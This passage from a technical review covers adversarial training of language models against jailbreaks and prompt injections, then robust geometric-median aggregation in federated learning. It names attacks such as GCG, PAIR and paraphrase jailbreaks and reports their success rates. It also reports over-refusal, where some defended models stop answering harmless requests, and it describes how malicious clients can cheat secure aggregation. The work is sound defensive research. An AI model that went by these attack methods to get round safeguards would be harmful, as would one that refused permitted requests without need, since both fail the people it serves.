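The one-dimensional case shows why. Let each $x_i$ be a single number with variance 1, let $W$ be a single number $s$, and let the prompt be long. The solution then simplifies to

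$$\hat{y}_q=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i\Big)x_q$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ the fraction is 1 and the prediction is correct. With $\varepsilon=s$ the fraction is one half, so any change an attacker makes to an example moves the output only half as far. The model has become less sensitive to everything in its prompt, including attacks that were absent from its training, but it also predicts only half the correct value when the prompt contains no attack.

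### ER-CAT and the shape of the embedding matrix

A singular value of 10 means that a change of size 1 in the input can become a change of size 10 in the embedding. A training ball of fixed radius then covers only very small input changes in that direction. Large singular values also raise the numerator of the bound, and a small minimum value lowers the denominator. With two singular values and $\varepsilon=1$, the ratio $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ is 1.4 if both values are 1.25, but 15.1 if they are 2 and 0.5, which have the same average.

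Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss and called the result ER-CAT, for embedding-regularised CAT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$$

They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks, and ran each attack prompt five times. To measure usefulness, they gave the models ordinary requests and had a large model compare each answer with one from Davinci003, an older reference model. The table shows the average attack success and the share of these comparisons won, in percent, for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT.

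| Model | GCG success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | PAIR success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
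| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT nearly doubled the win rate compared with CAT, though PAIR succeeded twice as often on Vicuna. On Llama 2, it reduced attack success with almost no further loss of usefulness. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT lowered the win rate by another 16 points but reduced the success of GCG and PAIR by only about one point, and BEAST, another suffix attack, succeeded 9.0% of the time instead of 4.4%.

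The gains are hard to attribute to the singular values, because the ER-CAT runs also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the CAT runs. Training a model less strongly to refuse would by itself leave it more helpful. Fu and Wang show no run that used the lower weight without the penalty. They also varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 and found little effect, which they attribute to how the optimiser rescales gradients. The penalty did bring the singular values closer together, and it lengthened training by 9% to 36%.

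### How far the linear result reaches

The theorem explains how robustness can pass between two continuous spaces joined by a matrix, but not how it passes to words, which is the hardest part to explain. Its attacker can change an input by any small amount, whereas someone typing a prompt has to swap whole tokens. Fu and Wang point out that a token can also be written as a vector, with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. But swapping one token for another always moves this vector by 1.41, whether the new token is a synonym or nonsense.

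The bound is also weak. According to the proof, its last term equals the variance of the correct answer and does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows. A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an error half the size of this term. So however large the radius is, the theorem does not guarantee better performance than that of an unresponsive model, and the one-dimensional formula shows that a large $\varepsilon$ pushes the model towards ignoring the prompt. Such a model is robust in the same sense as a chat model that refuses every request.

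The argument has another gap because the embedding matrix $W$ is trainable. In one dimension, the lowest reachable training loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2/(s^2+\varepsilon^2)$, so the model can reduce it by making $s$ larger, until the training attack is negligible and the model is as sensitive to its inputs as before. The proof treats the corresponding term as a constant, so the result is safest read as a statement about a fixed embedding matrix.

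A plausible mechanism is that training on shifted embeddings makes a model less responsive to many kinds of small disturbances. A string of odd tokens after a request may be such a disturbance, but a complete rewording of the request probably is not.

### The gap that paraphrases exposed

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues tested rewordings directly in *MixAT*. Besides PAIR, they used TAP, which searches a branching tree of rewrites, and PAP, which rewrites a request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. They retrained CAT on larger and newer models and compared it with training on PAP's paraphrases alone and with their own mixture of the two, also called MixAT. The table shows percentages of 40 harmful requests, except in the last column, which gives the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. The "any attack" column gives the share of requests broken by at least one attack in the whole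 set.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| | CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| | paraphrases only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| | MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | none | 70.0 | 82.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 72.5 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| | paraphrases only | 67.5 | 50.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
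| | MixAT | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | none | 70.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| | CAT | 12.5 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| | paraphrases only | 80.0 | 92.5 | 100 | 92.0 |
| | MixAT | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

CAT stopped most GCG attacks on all three models, but it did nothing against PAIR on Llama 3 and little on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Training on paraphrases helped against PAIR on those two models but left GCG as effective as before.

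MixAT combines them by moving the centre of the ball. In half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request $x$ with a paraphrase $x'$ and then searches for the worst embedding shift around that:

$$\hat{x}=x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

$\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases. The other batches use attacks on the plain request, as CAT does. The resulting models also resisted PAIR and TAP, whose rewrites were not in the training data.

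Alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks, without applying one on top of the other, worked less well. At least one attack then succeeded on 37.5% of requests for Llama 3, against 25.0% for MixAT. The difference is only five requests, but the two methods ranked the same way on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. Updating the attacks as the model trained also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them in advance on the original Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, about twice the rate for MixAT.

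MixAT remained vulnerable to GCG on Llama 3, where it did worse than CAT. Adding a small share of GCG prompts to the training lowered the attack's success rate to 2.5%, but increased training time on one H200 processor from 1 hour 40 minutes to nearly 13 hours. The Llama 3 and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with MixAT were also less helpful, refusing more safe prompts than the versions trained with CAT.

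These PAIR results differ sharply from those of Fu and Wang, in which CAT cut PAIR's success on Llama 3.1 from 41.8% to 5.0%. The two teams used different model versions, trained different layers and ran different implementations of the attack. Fu and Wang's CAT model also lost about half of its win rate, and a model that answers fewer requests of any kind gives PAIR fewer chances to succeed. PAIR success rates are hard to interpret without these details.

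### Giving the hard examples more weight

Another possible weakness is that CAT averages the loss over its adversarial examples, so a few requests on which the model still fails can disappear among many that it already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed a correction called WARDEN. It leaves the embedding attack alone and replaces the average of the losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ with

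$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}$$

This expression is the worst average loss over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a distance $r$ of equal weights, minus a small penalty, set by $\kappa$, for moving away from them. The gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. For example, if seven of eight harmful requests have a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of 2, ordinary averaging gives the one with the higher loss a weight of 12.5%. Its weight here is 51% when $\lambda+\kappa=1$, but only 15% when $\lambda+\kappa=10$.

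The method reduced attack success most where the original training had left it highest. On Mistral, average attack success fell from 44.1% to 20.6% against CAPO, with about the same usefulness, and from 10.0% to 5.6% against CAT. On Zephyr, it fell from 1.25% to zero against MixAT, but that difference is equivalent to only two successes in 160 attempts.

Some of the gains came with heavy over-refusal. CAPO's average on Zephyr fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of plainly harmless requests it answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. One CAT variant of Llama 3 blocked every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. The results also depended heavily on $\lambda$. Solving for it at every step gave the 20.6% on Mistral, while a fixed value of 5 gave 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting.

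Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, human-written jailbreak prompts, GCG, and AutoDAN, which refines jailbreak prompts automatically. They did not test PAIR, TAP or PAP, the attacks that had exposed CAT's gap, so their results do not show whether WARDEN narrows it. They acknowledge that giving hard examples extra weight does not guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

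### A different problem: instructions hidden in data

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas a prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding perturbations on Llama 3.1 8B as a way to train against prompt injections with little compute.

Each training example held a user's request, some data with an injected instruction, a good answer that addressed only the request, and a bad answer that obeyed the injection. The team trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. For the baseline, they inserted the injections as text, using fixed templates. For the embedding attack, they added ten extra vectors to the prompt, starting from the embeddings of common words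 such as "the" and "of", and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps to make the bad answer more likely.

They tried three positions for the vectors and tested each model on 9,160 examples with six kinds of fixed text injection. The attacker succeeded on an example if any of the six injections worked. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and GSM8K measures mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Training attack | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
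|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| fixed text only | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

None of the six configurations beat the fixed text. The two best came close, with about 200 successful attacks compared with 165 for the fixed text, but they lost 8 and 21 points on MMLU-Pro. More attack steps always lowered both attack success and ability.

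The loss of ability counts against the method. The attack success rates are weaker evidence, because the test left almost no room for improvement and used the same general kind of injection as the baseline's training. The model trained on fixed text looked secure on this test, but when Chen and colleagues let an attacker refine the wording over as many as 800 attempts, two search methods broke it on 84.6% and 89.1% of examples. They then used DPO to train a model on injections that a language model had optimised as text. Attacks succeeded against this model on 2.3% of the fixed test, slightly worse than the baseline, but the two search methods now succeeded on only 31.9% and 29.2% of examples. The fixed test missed this large benefit, and it could have missed a similar one in the embedding-trained models, for which they did not report results under the refined attacks.

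The set-up also differs from CAT in ways that could explain the failure. CAT shifts every token of a harmful request within a small ball, while this attack inserted new vectors and left the existing tokens unchanged. The loss may also have mattered, because DPO compares the model with a frozen original that receives the injected prompt, whereas CAPO's frozen model receives the clean prompt. Chen and colleagues developed a loss that also gives the frozen model the clean prompt. It reduced the success of the refined text attacks further, to about 12%, but they did not combine it with embedding perturbations.

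A general loss of sensitivity is a poorer fit for defending against injected instructions. A request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous wherever it appears, and the model should refuse every variant. An injected instruction, however, may be harmless in itself. One training example contained a request for an anagram of "fire", and obeying it was a mistake only because it came from the data. The model still has to read that data closely to do the user's task, so it can't become insensitive to it.

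### When to expect transfer

Protection is most likely to transfer to text attacks when the attack leaves the original request readable and the same response is right for every variant. GCG's suffixes against a refusal-trained model fit that description, and CAT reduced their success on all six of Fu and Wang's models and all four in *MixAT*'s main comparison. However, when Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT, GCG's success stayed at 32.5% on Llama 2 and rose from 10.0% to 22.5% on Llama 3, or from four requests in 40 to nine. Protection transfers much less reliably when the attacker rewrites the whole request. In that case, it is better to start the embedding search from real rewordings, although these must be produced during training.

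A larger radius is a poor substitute for such examples because it makes the model less sensitive in all directions, including those that carry the meaning of honest requests. Fu and Wang found that CAT's usefulness on Vicuna fell quickly as the radius grew.

Comparing a model trained on embedding perturbations only with an undefended model can overstate the benefit of the perturbations, since part of the gain may come from the extra training on good answers. A fairer test adds one model trained on the same data without perturbations and another trained on text attacks, and exposes all of them to attackers who can adapt their wording. These experiments concern refusals and injected instructions, so a model that answers exam questions needs its own test of this kind.

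The same conditions apply in federated training. Splitting the data among clients gives no extra reason to expect protection against embedding perturbations to carry over to text attacks. None of these experiments included the merging step, so the merged model may not keep the protection that each client's training produced.

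## Geometric median aggregation: the RFA algorithm

The server still has to merge the clients' adversarially trained models, and if it uses an ordinary average, a single malicious client can set the result to any value. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) replaced the average with the geometric median and called the method RFA, for robust federated aggregation. Clients train as they do in FedAvg, and only the merging rule changes.

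### A pull that does not grow with distance

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one. It is also the point with the smallest total distance to all the numbers, and this second description works for vectors too. For client models $w_1,\dots,w_m$ with weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, the geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises

$$g(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,\|z-w_k\|$$

The distance is Euclidean, and the weights are usually proportional to the clients' amounts of data, as in FedAvg. If the distances were squared, the minimiser would be the mean. The geometric median need not equal any client's model, and it is unique unless all the models lie on one line.

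Its robustness comes from the gradient:

$$\nabla g(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,\frac{z-w_k}{\|z-w_k\|}$$

Every fraction in this sum is a vector of length 1, so each client pulls the result towards its own model with a force of $\alpha_k$, however far away that model is. The geometric median is the point where these pulls cancel. For the mean, the corresponding term is $\alpha_k(z-w_k)$, whose length grows with distance, so a malicious client can gain influence by moving its model further away.

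Suppose a model has only two parameters and five clients have equal weight. The honest clients return $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$, and a malicious one returns $(101,1)$. The mean is $(21,1)$. By symmetry, the geometric median is at some point $(x,1)$, where the leftward pull of the two left-hand clients balances the rightward pull of the other three:

$$\frac{2x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}=\frac{2(2-x)}{\sqrt{(2-x)^2+1}}+1$$

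The solution is $x\approx 1.62$. The malicious client contributes only the 1 at the end of the equation, and its distance does not appear. If it moves to $(1000001,1)$, the mean moves to $(200001,1)$ but the geometric median does not change.

The malicious client still biases the result, shifting it by 0.62 from $(1,1)$, which is both the mean and the geometric median of the honest clients alone. It can cause a slightly larger shift of 0.82 from another direction, at $(101,101)$, which moves the geometric median to about $(1.58,1.58)$.

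The constant pull also means that the geometric median does little against malicious updates close to the honest ones, though it protects against distant ones. A malicious client at $(3,1)$ shifts the geometric median as far as one at $(1000001,1)$ does, but it moves the mean only to $(1.4,1)$. As long as the malicious client stays on this line and within about 3.1 of the honest mean, it shifts the ordinary average less than the geometric median.

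Because the pull is constant, a merely selfish client has no reason to exaggerate its update. For example, a hospital whose honest update is $(3,1)$ gains nothing by sending $(101,1)$. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, a talk on the published version of the method, Pillutla (2022) cites a proof that RFA is approximately strategy-proof with many independent clients, meaning that a client can hardly lie to move the result towards a point it wants.

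### How far a minority can move the result

Let $\theta$ be the malicious clients' share of the weight. Choose any reference point $z$, such as the best possible model, and let $r$ be the largest distance from $z$ to an honest client's model. The geometric median $\hat z$ then satisfies

$$\|\hat z-z\|\;\le\;\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\;r\qquad\text{if }\theta<\tfrac12$$

The proof takes a few lines. Call the left-hand side $D$ and imagine moving from $z$ to $\hat z$. By the triangle inequality, the move increases the distance to each honest client by at least $D-2r$ and reduces the distance to each malicious client by at most $D$. Because $\hat z$ minimises the total, the move cannot increase it:

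$$(1-\theta)(D-2r)-\theta D\le 0$$

Solving for $D$ gives the bound. If the server stops calculating while the total is still $\epsilon$ above the minimum, the bound grows by $\epsilon/(1-2\theta)$.

The factor in front of $r$ is 2.67 when malicious clients hold 20% of the weight, 6 at 40%, and 51 at 49%. In the example, $\theta=0.2$ and $r=\sqrt2$ for $z=(1,1)$, so the bound allows a shift of 3.77, several times what the malicious client achieved. The bound holds whatever the malicious clients send, but it is weaker when the clients' data differ, because the honest models are then farther apart.

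The guarantee fails at one half because the malicious clients can then pull on the geometric median as hard as the honest ones. At a point far from all the honest models, those models pull back in nearly the same direction with a combined force of almost $1-\theta$, while the malicious clients can pull outwards with a force of at most $\theta$. The honest pull is therefore stronger as long as $\theta$ is below one half. If $\theta$ is above one half, the malicious clients can all send the same vector, and the geometric median is then exactly that vector, wherever it is. Statisticians call the share of bad data needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far its breakdown point. The mean has a breakdown point of zero and the geometric median has one of 1/2, the highest possible.

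The same arithmetic applies to an honest client. If one large hospital holds 60% of the data and clients are weighted by how much data they hold, the geometric median is that hospital's model, and the others have no influence. A consortium with one dominant member would have to cap that member's weight or weight all members equally.

The limit of one half applies to the clients taking part in a given round, and many servers draw those at random. With a quarter of 1,000 clients malicious, a draw of ten contains five or more malicious ones in about one round in thirteen. Pillutla and colleagues saw the consequences: under a strong attack by a quarter of the clients, a few of their runs with 10 or 50 clients per round diverged. The published version of their theory calls for at least

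$$m\ge\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{2(\theta-\rho)^2}$$

clients per round, where $\rho$ is the malicious share of the whole population and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that their share of the sample exceeds $\theta$ at some point in $T$ rounds. To keep a population share of 25% below 40% in each of 100 rounds, with 99% probability, the server needs 205 clients per round. Ten hospitals that all take part in every round do not have this problem, because nothing is left to chance.

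Pillutla and colleagues also proved that training with RFA converges when fewer than half of the clients are corrupted and each round includes enough clients. The 2019 proof covers least-squares regression with a fixed set of features, where every client's data come from the same distribution. For the error to approach zero, clients must double their number of local training steps with each round. Neither the regression setting nor the shared distribution fits a group of hospitals fine-tuning a language model. The bound on a single merging step requires neither, so it is the more useful guarantee here.

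Two years before RFA, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Yudong Chen, Lili Su and Jiaming Xu, applied the geometric median to gradients in distributed learning. Their server groups the machines' gradients into batches, averages each batch, takes the geometric median of the averages and makes one gradient step. A malicious machine can spoil only its own batch, so the method works as long as a sufficient majority of batches are clean. It tolerates $q$ malicious machines out of $m$ if $2(1+\epsilon)q\le m$ for some small fixed $\epsilon$. RFA merges whole models instead of gradients, which lets each client take many training steps between uploads.

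### Weiszfeld's algorithm and its smoothed form

There is generally no closed formula for the geometric median. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for $z$ gives

$$z=\frac{\sum_k\beta_k w_k}{\sum_k\beta_k},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\|z-w_k\|}$$

This is a weighted average whose weights depend on the unknown $z$. Endre Weiszfeld's method, published in 1937, starts from a guess, computes the weights from it, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. Clients farther from the current guess get less weight in the average.

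The table shows the method applied to the five clients above, with the malicious client at $(101,1)$ and the ordinary mean as the first guess. The second coordinate stays at 1 throughout.

| Pass | First coordinate of the estimate | Malicious client's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start (mean) | 21.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.92 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.69 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.4% |
| Limit | 1.62 | 0.3% |

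The method fails if an estimate lands exactly on a client's model, because the distance is then zero and the weight is infinite. Weiszfeld's original rule keeps the estimate there, even if the geometric median is elsewhere. *FedReFT* (2025), a federated fine-tuning method that uses the same algorithm, therefore claims convergence only when the estimates avoid the clients' points. Dividing by very small distances is also numerically unstable.

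The smoothed version puts a floor under the distance:

$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\max\{\nu,\;\|z-w_k\|\}}$$

Pillutla and colleagues set $\nu=10^{-6}$. Programmers had long used this fix as a rule of thumb. The paper justified it by showing that the modified algorithm minimises a slightly rounded version of $g$, which differs from the original by at most $\nu/2$. After $t$ passes from a starting guess $z^{(0)}$ among or between the client models, the remaining error satisfies

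$$g(z^{(t)})-g(z^*)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|z^{(0)}-z^*\|^2}{\bar\nu\,t}+\frac{\nu}{2}$$

where $z^*$ is the true geometric median and $\bar\nu$ is the smallest distance to any client that the algorithm encounters on the way, or $\nu$ if that is larger.

This bound is pessimistic because its main term only halves when the number of passes doubles, while near the solution the algorithm usually removes a constant fraction of the remaining error in each pass, about two thirds in the example. In the experiments, three to five passes gave a good approximation. Fewer passes worked faster when few clients were corrupted, and more worked better when many were, so the team chose three as a compromise. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a rival aggregation rule, also ran RFA with three passes.

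Three passes are not always enough, however, because the error bound grows with the square of the distance from the starting guess to the geometric median. If the malicious client is at $(1000001,1)$ and the algorithm starts from the mean, now $(200001,1)$, the first three passes bring the first coordinate down to about 58,800, 15,400 and 3,900, and it takes ten passes to reach 1.76. The exact geometric median does not depend on how far away the malicious client is, but an approximation from too few passes can. Starting from $(0,1)$, close to the honest models, three passes give 1.51 even with the malicious client a million units away. A server that can run only a few passes should therefore start from a point that malicious clients cannot influence in that round, such as the previous global model.

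### Computing it without seeing any client's model

A client's update can reveal something about its private data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum or average of the updates. Pillutla explains the idea with two clients and modular arithmetic.

Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100, and the clients hold 30 and 45. They agree on a random number that the server does not know, say 88. The first client adds it and sends 18, because $30+88=118$, which wraps around to 18. The second subtracts it and sends 57, because $45-88=-43$, which wraps around to 57. Each message alone looks random, but they add up to 75, the correct total. Real protocols do this for many clients and for every parameter.

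Sums are easy to compute in this way, but medians are not. Secure protocols for general nonlinear functions exist, but their extra communication grows with the number of parameters, which may be in the billions. RFA avoids them because every pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm is a weighted average:

1. The server sends its current estimate $z$ to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from $z$ to its own model and computes its weight $\beta_k$.
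3. The clients use secure aggregation to compute $\sum_k\beta_kw_k/\sum_k\beta_k$, which becomes the next estimate.

The server learns each new estimate but no client's model or weight. To protect privacy, the published version of RFA also requires that no client's share of the total weight come too close to 1. Otherwise, if the estimate were very close to one client's model, that client would receive nearly all the weight, and the average would reveal its model.

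Communication triples because each of the three passes needs a new upload the size of the trained parameters. For a fully trained model of 130 gigabytes, each client uploads 390 gigabytes per round. The increase is much easier to handle with a rank-8 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, where each client sends 196,608 numbers instead of 65,536. The clients train only once per round, so their training computation hardly changes. In the experiments with little or no corruption, RFA matched FedAvg's progress per training round but needed about three times as many secure averages.

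RFA also has a one-pass version, which needs no more communication than FedAvg. It starts from zero and weights each client's update by the inverse of its length, so that large updates count for less. Pillutla reports that even this version improves robustness. With a quarter of the data corrupted, a linear model for recognising handwriting reached 51.4% accuracy with one pass and 52.8% with three, compared with 41.2% under FedAvg.

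If the clients, such as the members of a consortium, trust the server with their individual updates, the server can run all the passes itself after a single upload from each client. The computation for each pass is proportional to the number of clients times the number of parameters, which is small compared with training. Pillutla argues that, with existing cryptographic techniques, a federated system can have only two of robustness, privacy and low communication. RFA compromises by accepting a modest increase in communication.

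### Clients that cheat during the aggregation

RFA's guarantee covers faulty hardware, bad training data, data that an attacker changes in response to the current model, and clients that skip training and send an arbitrary vector. It assumes that every client, even a malicious one, keeps the same vector through all the aggregation passes and computes its weight correctly.

Clients calculate their own weights, and the server cannot check them. Suppose the malicious client at $(101,1)$ behaves correctly for two passes and then reports a weight 100,000 times too large in the third. The result is about $(100.8,1)$ instead of $(1.84,1)$. The client could also report the right weight but replace its vector with a much larger one. Both attacks work because the last pass is still a weighted average. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand this kind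 of client.

They suggest secure enclaves as a possible remedy. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner alter it, so a client could not falsify the weight. A server with access to the individual models does not need enclaves, because it computes the weights itself. Secure aggregation therefore weakens RFA's protection against a determined saboteur while protecting honest clients' privacy, and a federation's operators have to decide which risk concerns them more.

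### Tests on handwriting and Shakespeare

The 2019 experiments used two datasets that divide naturally among clients. EMNIST contains images of handwritten digits and letters. Each of its 1,000 simulated clients was one writer, and the median client had 160 training images. The team trained a linear model and a small convolutional network to tell 62 characters apart. In the Shakespeare data, each of 628 clients was one role in a play, such as Brutus in *Julius Caesar*. The team trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences, to predict the next character from the previous 20.

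The team tuned the learning rates for FedAvg on clean data and used the same rates for RFA. They ran each experiment five times and tested two kinds of corruption. RFA used three aggregation passes.

The first was bad data, in which corrupted EMNIST clients trained on photographic negatives of their images and corrupted Shakespeare clients trained on reversed text. These clients still followed the training procedure. RFA was clearly more accurate than FedAvg for the linear model, and its progress varied less between runs when a quarter of the data was corrupted. The methods performed about equally on the two neural networks. In the paper's supplement, FedAvg was slightly ahead on the convolutional network, where RFA had not converged before its communication budget ran out.

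A plausible explanation for the tie is that a network with enough capacity may learn both negatives and ordinary images, so the bad data do little harm. But Pillutla and colleagues caution that the effect of corrupted data on neural networks is poorly understood.

The second kind of corruption was an attack on the average itself. The malicious clients knew what everyone else would send and chose their own vectors so that the weighted mean became the negative of its correct value. If all the clients would honestly have sent the same vector $u$, and malicious ones held a quarter of the weight, each malicious client would have to send $-7u$:

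$$\tfrac34u+\tfrac14(-7u)=-u$$

FedAvg diverged under this attack in almost every setting, whereas RFA converged even with a quarter of the weight corrupted. The exception was the Shakespeare model with 1% corruption, where FedAvg did not diverge. The server sampled only 5% of the roles in each round, so a malicious client took part in about one round in twenty. RFA's accuracy did not drop in that setting.

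This is good evidence that RFA stops attacks that rely on very large updates, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, because the attack tested was designed to defeat the mean. An attacker who knows that the server uses a geometric median would send ordinary-sized updates that all pull in the same harmful direction, as the client at $(3,1)$ did. The Shakespeare network also had only 128 hidden units, so it is a poor stand-in for a modern language model.

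Without any corruption, RFA lowered the linear EMNIST model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and later tests found smaller drops on the Shakespeare model and on a set of tweets. Pillutla reduced the EMNIST gap to 0.3 points by letting each client keep some parameters private. Other robust rules also do worse on clean data. According to *Robust and efficient aggregation for distributed learning* (2022), rules based on medians and trimmed means need considerably more participants than the mean to reach the same performance.

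### How other robust rules treat the same five clients

Most comparisons include three alternatives. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean, which *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes as a simpler strategy, drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the one client model whose nearest neighbours are closest to it. The table shows what each rule returns for the five clients in the example, with the malicious one at $(101,1)$. In this example, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, and Krum assumes one malicious client.

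| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean | Needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (21, 1) | 20 | no |
| Geometric median | (1.62, 1) | 0.62 | no |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1 | no |
| Trimmed mean | (1.33, 1) | 0.33 | yes |
| Krum | one of the four honest models | 1.41 | yes |

Moving the malicious client to $(1000001,1)$ changes only the first row. The trimmed mean does best here, but it depends on trimming enough values. If two clients send huge values for the same parameter and the server drops only one value at each end, one huge value stays in the average and can move it as far as the attacker likes. Krum always returns a model that one client sent and discards all the others. A variant called multi-Krum discards fewer models by averaging several of those with the best scores.

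The ranking in a toy example is weak evidence of how the methods compare in real training. Later tests trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 877 Twitter users as clients and reversed labels on the corrupted clients. RFA was more robust than the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, even though the trimmed mean was given the exact level of corruption. Multi-Krum, which was also given that level, did better than RFA. A real server would have to guess the level to use the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. It would also have to see every client's model to use any of the three alternatives, because none of them works through secure averages alone.

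## The geometric median when honest clients' data differ

The geometric median limits the influence of a minority of clients, whether or not they are malicious. It discounts an honest client with unusual data, such as the only children's hospital in a group, just as it would a malicious one. When honest updates differ widely, a harmful update can also resemble them, and several published attacks are designed to keep their updates within this normal spread.

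Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, examined the distances between ten clients' updates in one round of training on very different data. One malicious update was closer to an honest client's update than another honest update was. Differences between clients' data also make attacks more damaging. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, simulated 200 clients learning to read handwritten digits under a combination of attacks. RFA's accuracy fell by more than 31% as the clients' data became less alike. The FedEAT paper presents the geometric median as a way to cope with differences in clients' data, but the median's guarantee is weakest when the data differ.

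### How far the result can miss the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, judge a merging rule by how far its result can be from the honest clients' average, relative to how much those clients differ among themselves. Suppose $n$ clients send vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $f$ of them, fewer than half, are malicious. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

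$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the group's average, and the right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. The condition covers every possible group because the honest clients' identities are unknown.

For the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with

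$$\kappa=4\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2$$

With ten clients, two of them malicious, $f/(n-2f)=2/6$ and $\kappa=4\times(4/3)^2\approx 7.1$. With four malicious clients, $f/(n-2f)=4/2$ and $\kappa=4\times 3^2=36$. The square roots of $\kappa$, 2.67 and 6, are the same factors as in RFA's bound on a single merging step. Here they multiply the honest clients' typical distance from their average, whereas in RFA's bound they multiply the largest distance from a reference point.

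The formula gives $\kappa=4$ even when every client is honest ($f=0$), so the geometric median can still differ from the honest average. The trimmed mean's coefficient is zero in that case because it trims nothing and returns the ordinary mean.

### An error that more training cannot remove

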